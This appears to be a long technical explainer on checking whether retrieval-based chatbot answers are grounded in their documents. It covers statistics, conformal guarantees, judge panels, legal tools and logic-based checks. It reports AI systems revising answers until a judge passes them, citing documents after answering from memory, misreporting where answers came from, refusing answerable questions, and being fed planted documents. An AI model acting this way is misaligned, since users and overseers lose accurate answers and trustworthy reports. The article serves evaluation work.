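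An operator who doesn't know how errors cluster would need an error rate of 0.05% per claim to keep the risk of at least one error in a 20-claim answer below 1%. A buyer comparing products should therefore ask whether an advertised error rate is per claim or per whole answer.

### When a test finds no misses

Suppose a vendor tests its check on 300 ungrounded answers and the check catches them all. The false acceptance rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is low but not low enough to rule out a 1% rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

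Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: if something never happens in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody reported a side effect. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to grounding checks. If the annotators overlooked the subtlest errors, the answers containing them were not among the 300, so the test doesn't show whether the check would have caught them.

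Demonstrating a low error rate takes a lot of work. Showing that a check's false acceptance rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on 3,000 ungrounded answers without a single miss. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are ungrounded, people would have to read about 150,000 answers to find that many. Writing ungrounded answers for the test takes far less work, but a check that catches 3,000 of those may still miss errors the chatbot makes itself.

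### What a statistical guarantee adds

Some researchers offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a measured error rate. The most common approach, conformal prediction, can use any score to set a threshold that limits one kind of error.

To set the pass threshold for a grounding check, an operator could collect 599 answers that people have found ungrounded and rank them by the check's score. The 30th-highest score becomes the threshold, and only answers that score above it pass. If a new ungrounded answer resembles those 599, it is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the combined ranking. It passes if it lands in the top 30, so its chance of passing is 30/600, or 5%. This is true for any score, even one that is very bad at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

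The method doesn't limit how many good answers it flags, however. Sinha used it with the combined similarity and entailment score described earlier, aiming to catch 95% of ungrounded answers. On false answers swapped in from other questions, it caught 96% and flagged no good ones. On RAGTruth, whose errors are natural, it caught 94.5% but flagged 88% of the supported answers. On HaluEval it also came close to its target, but only by flagging every supported answer.

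The guarantee on the RAGTruth check limits the share of ungrounded answers that pass, but a reader needs to know how likely a passed answer is to be ungrounded. By Bayes' rule, a pass on RAGTruth multiplies the odds that an answer is ungrounded by 0.055/0.123, or 0.45, which makes it weak evidence of grounding. A pass from the TRIVIA+ judge multiplies those odds by 0.25, even though that judge has no guarantee and misses three times as many ungrounded answers. If 2% of all answers are ungrounded, 0.9% of those that pass the guaranteed check would be ungrounded, compared with 0.5% for the TRIVIA+ judge.

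Other conformal methods delete doubtful claims instead of blocking whole answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Software splits each calibration answer into claims, scores them and finds the lowest threshold that leaves only factual claims. It then chooses one threshold high enough for the required share of these answers. If the operator tolerates an error rate of α, the method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that all the claims left in a new answer are factual.

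An answer with no claims left meets this standard, because nothing in it is false. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, show how much this matters. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia and answer questions from three collections, then filtered its claims with a target of 95%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, only 17% of the answers had anything left, and 89% of those were fully supported. The figures below are for 100 such questions:

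| | No filter | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answer | 65 | 15 |
| Answer with an unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Blank | 0 | 83 |

By the formal standard, 98 of the 100 filtered answers are fully supported, which beats the target, but only 15 would be useful to a reader. The other two collections did better. On TriviaQA, 51% of the answers had something left after filtering, and 96% of those were fully supported. The experiment used only 60 questions from each collection. GPT-6 Luna also judged whether its own claims were supported, so errors that it can't recognise would not appear in these figures.

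The number of calibration cases also limits the error rate a conformal method can certify. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that n cases can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1). With 82 cases, that limit is 1.2%, so a 1% error rate can't be certified however good the system is. Certifying a 0.1% error rate requires at least 999 cases.

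### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case could have been any of the calibration cases. According to the same paper, this condition can fail if someone updates the system after calibration or if people choose their questions to defeat it. If a company's supplier replaces the chatbot's model, the company therefore loses the guarantee until it calibrates again.

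Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters for conformal filtering. They filtered answers written by small open models, setting the threshold once with claims from similar answers and once with 50 claims written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of filtered answers that were entirely factual could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target, though not with every model, and it did so by deleting many more true claims.

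A second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones that a language model had written to sound plausible. The more false claims there were, the further the filtered answers fell below the target. When the researchers added enough similar false claims to the calibration set, the results met the target again, but many more answers came out empty. An operator would also have to know in advance how common such claims would be.

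These failures break the theorem's assumption rather than contradict the theorem, so an operator has to keep checking the assumption with fresh labels. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all new cases. An overall error rate of 5% could be 1% on routine questions and 30% on rare ones.

### Asking again and asking more judges

Repetition offers a different kind of guarantee. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that if a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability q, and q is below one half, a majority of K independent votes will accept it with a probability of at most

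e^(−2K(½ − q)²)

The bound on a majority vote's error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of independent votes, K, grows. For a judge that is wrong 25% of the time, the exact error rate falls to 16% with three votes and about 1.2% with 17.

Rautenberg and Schippkus's experiments matched the predictions, but the tasks were much easier than checking a policy document. A small language model had to find, for example, the sixth word of a sentence. The judge was a program that had the right answer and reversed its verdict at random a quarter of the time, so its mistakes were independent by design.

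A real judge that misreads a passage tends to misread it again, and extra votes don't correct a repeated mistake. The theorem requires q to be below one half for the answer in question, not on average. If a judge passes a particular bad answer nine times in ten, voting makes that answer more likely to pass. Some judges have low flip rates, which makes voting less useful, because a second vote adds nothing when the verdict never changes.

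Using different models should help more, but they share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same task as an entailment classifier, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above 2.6. The first five judges were worth about 90% as much as all nine, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues at Wells Fargo that juries stop improving at about five to eight members.

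Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Some of these may be matters of opinion, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label, and people disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs. But the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences Kohli tried.

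Other results are more favourable to panels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 judge set-ups were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every one of its members. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on average only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped, depending on the task. These newer models may be less alike than Kohli's nine. But judges share some errors by chance, so an operator would still need to measure how often a panel is unanimously wrong.

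The judge can also make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. If both models read "may be available" as "is available", the chatbot will make the mistake and the judge will pass it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this by having models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easy each error was to accept, it reports that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, perhaps because of shared blind spots or a familiar style. If a company uses the same model as chatbot and judge, a false acceptance rate measured on other models' mistakes may therefore be too low.

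### Answers revised until they pass

Some systems send a rejected answer back to a language model with the reasons for the rejection, then check the new version. This can repair real faults, such as a missing condition, but it also gives a bad answer many chances to pass the check.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) tested such a loop on 522 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, taken from the ConditionalQA dataset. Some of the answers were sound, and others had missing, wrong or contradictory conditions. When a check rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 used the check's feedback to revise it, up to ten times. The table gives the share of answers that each check accepted. The last column covers 14 questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the document.

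| Check | Before revision | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Unanswerable questions with an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| Ensemble of three judge calls | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Amazon's logic-based check | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |

Most of the single judge's change came in the first round. Part of it was probably legitimate, because about two thirds of the original answers were sound and the judge accepted only 42% at first. But the ensemble rejected about 44% of the answers that the single judge ended up accepting, and a judge using one of the FACTS Grounding prompts rejected about 19%. The logic-based check rejected about 90%, but that figure overstates the problem because the check also rejects most sound answers.

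The 14 unanswerable questions are the clearest warning, but 14 is an upper limit on the single judge's errors with these questions. Bayless and colleagues counted every accepted answer to them as an error, yet a judge would be right to accept a revised answer that said the document doesn't settle the question. Some revisions may have taken that form, since the revision prompt included instructions to be consistent with the source and to avoid being "overly specific".

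Repeated checking alone explains much of the rise. Before any revision, the single judge accepted 15.6% of bad answers. If every revision were equally bad and had the same independent chance of passing, 85% of bad answers would pass within eleven checks, counting the original and ten revisions. In the real loop, bad answers passed sooner than this. Each revision responded to the judge's own objections, and the same model judged and rewrote the answers, so any blind spot it had would affect both tasks.

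When a model revises an answer until it passes the check, the false acceptance rate measured on first drafts no longer applies. Conformal guarantees also fail, because the calibration answers were not revised this way. If nearly every answer eventually passes, a pass barely changes the odds that an answer is ungrounded, and any improvement has to come from the revisions. An operator can measure that improvement only by having people label the final answers. Limiting the number of revisions and running the final version through a different check, whose feedback the rewriting model never saw, would reduce the problem. Some ungrounded answers will still pass both checks if the checks make the same mistakes.

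## Supported is not the same as true, complete or taken from the documents

A check that never made a mistake about support would still pass some bad answers. Suppose that an online shop's returns page reads, "The return period is 30 days from delivery." A customer who received earphones 20 days ago asks the shop's chatbot whether they can go back. The chatbot replies, "The return period is 30 days from delivery," and cites the page. The reply copies its source word for word, so it passes under any definition of support. It could still fail the customer:

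| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Outdated document** | The shop cut the period to 14 days in May but left the old page in the collection. |
| **Mistaken document** | An employee typed 30 instead of 20. |
| **Planted document** | A fraudster added a false returns page. |
| **Conflicting documents** | Another page gives the period as 14 days. |
| **Missing passage** | A separate page rules out returns of opened earphones, but the search didn't find it. |
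| **Omitted exception** | The search found that page, but the answer left the rule out. |
| **Wrong question** | The customer had asked how long a refund takes to arrive. |
| **Different origin** | The model remembered that many shops allow 30 days, then added the citation. |

### When the documents are wrong

If the passages are all true and entail the answer, the answer is true. But a false passage can make the answer false, and the check can't detect this because it compares the answer only with the passages. If 3% of a chatbot's answers rest on an outdated rule, even a flawless check will pass them all. Errors in the documents add to the residual error discussed in the previous section.

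If the collection includes customer reviews or public web pages, an outsider may be able to plant a document that gives a false return period. The check will then pass an answer that repeats the false period and fail one that gives the shop's real period from the model's memory.

When documents conflict, it is unclear what "supported" means. If one page gives a 30-day return period and another gives 14 days for the same purchase, they can't both be true, so under the logical definition they together entail every sentence, including one that promises 90 days. No practical check applies the definition that strictly, but a method like SummaC, which keeps only the best-matching passage for each sentence, could pass both "30 days" and "14 days". Someone has to know which page is in force to choose between them.

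### Missing exceptions and unanswered questions

If the rule about opened earphones is on a page that the search missed, the check can't take it into account.

Even if the search finds the rule, "The return period is 30 days from delivery" is still a sentence from the documents. A rater following the AIS instructions would reject it as misleading, but other standards are deliberately designed not to penalize omissions. *MAM-AI*, the study of a system for nurses and midwives, counts a wrong dose as a faithfulness failure but not an incomplete answer, because an omission "invents nothing". That makes sense for measuring invention, but an answer that gave the right dose and left out who must not take the drug would count as faithful.

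*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares four systems that answer questions from stored conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the source evidence supported every checkable claim in an answer, without seeing whether the answer had been marked correct. Depending on the system, 62% to 82% of answers were fully grounded, and about 6% to 11% of those were not correct. This can happen when an answer leaves out some of the items the question asked for.

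A supported answer can also address the wrong question. A customer who asks when a refund will arrive and reads that the period is 30 days may wait a month before complaining. Amazon's relevance score is meant to catch this, but Google's check has no equivalent score.

Some measures of faithfulness give a higher score to a system that has no documents. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that used retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while the same kind of system scored 0.978 without them. This happened because the measure counted only contradictions, and a system with no passages had nothing to contradict.

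### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search program based on similarity returns its closest matches even if none of them answers the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives Bong's year of birth. If the search returns a passage about an award the film won in 2019 instead of the one with Bong's year of birth, everything it returns is about the right film, but the answer is missing.

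One study tested 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, on 300 questions with sufficient evidence in the documents and 300 without. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered from the documents.

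| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

None of these is a leading commercial model. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested nine models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, on 35 questions about Mexican regulations with partial or missing evidence. The models claimed in 38% of responses that the text supported an answer it didn't contain, and they declined to answer in only 9%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the prompt required an answer every time and a machine labeled the responses with no human check.

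An AI can give more wrong answers with incomplete documents than with none. Chen, Hua and Xiao cite an earlier experiment by Joren and colleagues in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

A perfect grounding check would catch an invented year of birth, but it would pass a reply that gave the director's name and left out the year. Detecting missing information before the model writes anything saves work and lets the software search again.

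Chen, Hua and Xiao built a detector for this called RINSE, which adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover each part of the question, and the second whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer. The third comes from the internal state of a small language model that reads the passages together. In tests on pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, RINSE ranked the sufficient side higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 78.4%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna because it gave yes-or-no verdicts. It gave both sides of many pairs the same verdict, and each tie counted as half a success.

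Ranking pairs is easier than deciding which questions to block. When RINSE decided whether the 12 models should answer, the average share of questions with insufficient evidence that they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of questions with sufficient evidence that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 questions lacked sufficient evidence, then at those rates it would answer about 12 fewer of them and about 70 fewer of the other 900.

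These tests remove a fact needed to answer the question. A missing exception is probably harder to detect, because the remaining passages seem to answer the question in full. Nothing on the returns page suggests that another page has a rule about earphones.

Researchers also disagree about what "sufficient" means. Chen, Hua and Xiao treat it as a property of the question and the passages alone. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) defines evidence as sufficient if a given model can reach the right answer by combining it with what the model learned in training. That definition is useful for predicting whether the model will be right. But an answer that depends partly on training isn't fully supported by the documents, so Chen, Hua and Xiao's definition suits a system whose answers must rest on them.

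### Whether the scores catch wrong answers

Operators may care less about support than about whether a low score means an answer is wrong. Sardana and Mueller (2025) tested this for five detectors in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, using six sets of questions. Two sets were about company finances and two about medical research. One asked for simple explanations of complicated subjects, and one required counting, sorting or arithmetic on Wikipedia passages.

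The results varied widely by subject. The best detectors caught wrong answers reliably on both medical sets, but none did very well on the simple explanations. On the counting and arithmetic questions, only a GPT-4o-mini judge and a product called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) seemed very useful.

TLM was among the best detectors on all six sets. Cleanlab owns TLM and published the comparison on its own website, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Neither TLM nor the judge is purely a grounding check. The judge is asked whether the answer is "good and accurate", and TLM combines a model's assessment of its own answer with the consistency of repeated answers. Vectara's HHEM, which does measure agreement with the context, was not among the best on any set.

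The answers to most of these questions are stated in the supplied passages or can be inferred from them, so a supported answer was usually also correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the detectors would work if a document were out of date.

### Legal tools that cite real sources

In law, a real document can easily give false support. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three tools that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers wrote or collected over 200 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools got wrong.

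An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

These rates combine mistakes that a flawless check of support would catch with others that it would miss. The last column is an inference from the examples, since the study didn't test any grounding checks:

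| Tool and answer | What was wrong | Flawless check of support |
|---|---|---|
| **Westlaw:** in *Robers v. U.S.*, the Supreme Court held that receiving collateral counts as the return of part of a loan. | The court held the opposite. | Flags it |
| **Westlaw:** in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognized players' rights in their digital content. | The court was describing what the defendant had announced. | Flags it |
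| **Lexis+:** a Missouri law makes camping on state land a misdemeanor, citing *Byrd v. State*. | The court struck down the law in that very case. | Passes it if the context includes only the court's description of the law |
| **Lexis+:** the "undue burden" test applies to abortion laws, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. | The test comes from an earlier case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. | Passes it |

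The error in the abortion example is the hardest to spot. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court has overturned, and the answer relies on that case's description of *Casey*. Magesh and colleagues call the answer "misgrounded" because the documents supplied don't state the governing law, though they note that computer scientists might call such an answer grounded because it sticks to those documents. The example comes from a trial run and isn't included in the percentages.

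*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source supports a claim only if it has authority in the right jurisdiction and court, at the right date and stage of the proceedings. Two identical paragraphs from different courts can therefore have different legal force, and comparing the texts won't show this unless the software also supplies the court, the date and the case's later history.

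The percentages are out of date. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that they seem to have tested older versions of the products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that researchers publish few evaluations of legal AI while the tools change quickly. The problem hasn't gone away. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

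### What a check of support is good for

A grounding check shouldn't be faulted for missing a false document, because it was never meant to test truth. It is useful where someone else vouches for the documents. For example, a hospital's pharmacists may approve a dosing guide, but their approval doesn't cover what a model writes after reading it. If a reliable check showed that an answer stayed within the guide, their approval would cover that answer too, but someone would still have to look for omissions.

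A check of support also catches correct answers that a model gave from memory instead of from the documents, which a test of correctness misses. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for specialist Greek texts, scores faithfulness separately from correctness for this reason. It calls answering from memory "the failure a retrieval system exists to prevent". A hospital might want to block such answers because a remembered dose could be right for most hospitals but wrong for its own patients.

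For some tasks, support is most of what matters. A summary of a witness statement should report what the witness claimed, even if the claim is false. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal tools against the facts, accept that agreement with the input would matter more for summarizing documents or analysing contracts. The objection that a supported answer may be false is fairer when a vendor promises accurate information, as Microsoft does in its guide.

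### Answers from memory with citations attached

Even if the documents are true and complete and support the answer, the model may not have used them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital may have read this in the supplied document, or it may have remembered it and then looked for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. Both processes produce the same answer and citation.

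Anyone who has the answer and the documents can check whether the documents support the answer, because support is a relation between the two texts. Whether the answer causally depends on the documents is harder to check from the texts alone, because it depends on what the model would have written if the documents had been different. Testing this usually means changing the documents and running the model again.

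Wallat and colleagues did this by taking a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, adding it to a different document and asking the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The model might have cited some of those documents without the planted words, and these figures include no baseline to show how often. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) includes one in a similar test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. For documents the model had already cited elsewhere, the citation rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the first rate was not evidence that planting led to citations. For relevant documents the model hadn't cited,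 the baseline was zero, and the rate with the planted words was 9% to 15% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set based on web text.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

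This shows that the model chose its citation by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more generous reading, in which the model was following its instructions, because the planted passage now contained the words of the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that it relies heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names, when deciding whether to cite, which favours the word-matching explanation.

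Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

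### Altering and removing passages

Researchers can test where an answer came from by changing the fact it depends on. In the shop example, they would replace "30 days" with "45 days" throughout the passages and ask again. The chatbot used the passages if it now answers 45, and relied on memory if it still answers 30.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly by changing dates. They discarded cases where the model gave both values or neither. Of the remaining claims, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters) and 15.7% for Llama. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

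The test is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed only the body of each passage, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they also changed the titles and dropped questions that revealed the value, the measured rates fell by about half.

The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory |
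|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

When a passage gives an absurd date, a model may answer from memory, even though it might have relied on the original passage. The test therefore measures how a model resolves a conflict between its memory and the documents, which is only indirect evidence of what it does when the two agree. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false value but added a warning that the source seemed wrong.

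Abbas and colleagues also ran an entailment classifier on these answers. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with its memory. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail on unaltered documents, but here the cited passages no longer contained the model's number, so a sound check of support should have flagged the claims made from memory. The classifier seems to have missed the changed numbers and therefore to have misjudged support as well as origin.

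Removing passages is a weaker test. If two pages give the return period as 30 days, removing one may not change the answer, even if the model relied on it. Removing both may not change it either, if the model also learned the figure in training. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less likely the model's claim became when they removed one passage. This measure separated the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5.

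Comparing the model's predictions of the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, averaging about 0.79, but this mostly reflects what the model had already learned. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without the passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

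Asking the model where its answer came from is simpler, but the reply may not be reliable. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four models produce such replies. After a model had answered a simple factual question, they removed or replaced the document in its stored internal state and then asked for the source. The reply never changed. In another test, they left the document alone and replaced the stored state for the question and answer with that from another run, which had the same wording but a different document. The reply then always matched the other run. The models were therefore using a trace left by answering the question, not rereading the document. That trace may record only that a relevant document was present, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that the replies are accurate in general.

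### When origin matters

A customer who wants to know the return period needs only a supported answer. If the shop's current page gives 30 days, it doesn't matter whether the model got the figure from the page or from its training, because the customer can open the page and see the rule. The shop wrote the page without consulting the model, so the page is good evidence of the shop's policy either way. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim that didn't come from it.

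Where an answer came from matters more when the documents disagree, because a model that starts with an answer from its training may cite the page that agrees with it and leave out the one that doesn't. It also matters to anyone who has to explain a decision later. If a doctor records that a dose came from the hospital's guide, but the model produced it from training and then added the citation, the record is wrong about how the system reached its answer, even if the dose is right.

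The shop's main risk comes when it changes its policy. As long as the period is 30 days, a chatbot that answers from memory gives the same answer as one that reads the page, and both pass every check. If the shop cuts the period to 14 days and updates the page, the first chatbot may still answer 30 days. A flawless check would flag that answer, but a real one might miss the changed number, as the entailment classifier did. The shop can test for this in advance by changing the number in a copy of its documents and seeing whether the chatbot's answer changes.

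## How checks based on logic or exact quotation compare

Most of the checks described so far estimate whether a document supports an answer, and they can miss a single changed number. Two other kinds of check replace part of that estimate with an exact computation. A logic-based check translates the document and the answer into formulas, and a program then works out whether the answer follows. A quotation or citation check searches the documents for the words or sources that an answer cites. Both computations are reliable, so the value of each check depends on how much of the estimate it replaces.

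### How Amazon's logic-based check works

Amazon sells both a grounding check and a logic-based check. The grounding check works with whatever passages the search returns, but the logic-based product, Automated Reasoning checks, needs a document of rules that the company using it has prepared in advance, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook.

In the method Bayless and colleagues describe, software splits the policy into short passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules. For a park's price list, one variable might record whether it is low season, and one rule might be "if it is low season, the fee is 0.75 times the base fee". The software then uses the cosine similarity of the variables' embeddings to merge those that seem to mean the same thing. People can read the finished rules in plain English, run test questions and correct mistakes.

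When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in Amazon's tests) separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the visitor may enter.

A solver then tests the conclusion. This program searches for values of the variables that make a set of formulas true together. It can combine the rules and premises with the negation of the conclusion and look for a case that fits them all. The conclusion follows if no such case exists, and any case the solver finds is a counterexample.

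In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Result | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion must be true |
| **Invalid** | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The conclusion must be false |
| **Satisfiable** | Neither of the above | The conclusion could be true or false |
| **Impossible** | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the rules |

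By default, all three translations must agree, or the check reports an ambiguous translation instead of a verdict. The solver also compares the translations, so two formulas that are worded differently but mean the same thing count as agreeing. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product only reports its findings, and any blocking of answers has to be done by the customer's software.

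### The park-admission example

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost 60 cents and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

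A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. The answer looks right until someone works out the price with credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 on credits, or $32.125 |
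| With 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.34** |

Using 15 credits reduces the discount but still saves enough to bring the total six cents under budget. Only 15 works, because 10 credits save too little and 20 would cover more than half the fee.

Two judge models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer. Both correctly calculated $35.75, then dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price. The logic-based check returned "satisfiable" because the solver found the case with 15 credits. This result means the chatbot's "no" doesn't follow from the policy.

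But that result depends on how the software interpreted the tax rule. It taxed the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the $38.125 fee instead, the total is about $35.94, and the chatbot was right to say no. All three translations of the answer agreed, which gave a confidence score of 1.0, but they used the same rules, which already specified what the tax applies to. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the rules are right.

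### The ConditionalQA comparison

Bayless and colleagues compared their check with others on the 522 ConditionalQA pairs from the repeated-revision experiment. Of these answers, 349 were valid and 173 were not. Among the invalid answers, 103 had the wrong conditions, 52 lacked a necessary condition, 4 combined contradictory conditions, and 14 responded to questions that couldn't be settled from the document. The researchers made most of the invalid answers by deliberately altering valid ones, and the resulting errors are of a kind that suits a logic-based check. Nobody corrected the extracted rules by hand.

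The last column is calculated from the published counts. It gives the residual error if 5% of a chatbot's answers were bad.

| Check | False acceptance | Valid answers accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based, three translations agree | 2.5% | 15.6% | 0.84% |
| Logic-based, one translation | 4.2% | 31.7% | 0.70% |
| Judge model, three verdicts agree | 5.0% | 29.0% | 0.90% |
| Judge model, one verdict | 15.6% | 53.5% | 1.5% |
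| SelfCheckGPT | 15.0% | 71.3% | 1.1% |
| MiniCheck | 28.9% | 69.3% | 2.1% |

Amazon's logic-based check with three translations let through the fewest bad answers, half as many as three agreeing judges. But it also accepted about half as many good ones, so an answer that passes either check is about equally likely to be good. If 500 of 10,000 answers were bad, Amazon's check would pass about 1,480 good answers and 13 bad ones, while the three judges would pass about 2,760 good and 25 bad.

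The version with one translation gives better evidence for the logical approach because it beat the three judges on both measures, but the margin is small, at 22 false acceptances against 26. Requiring three translations to agree cut false acceptances further but also rejected more than half of the valid answers that had passed, which made a pass slightly less reliable.

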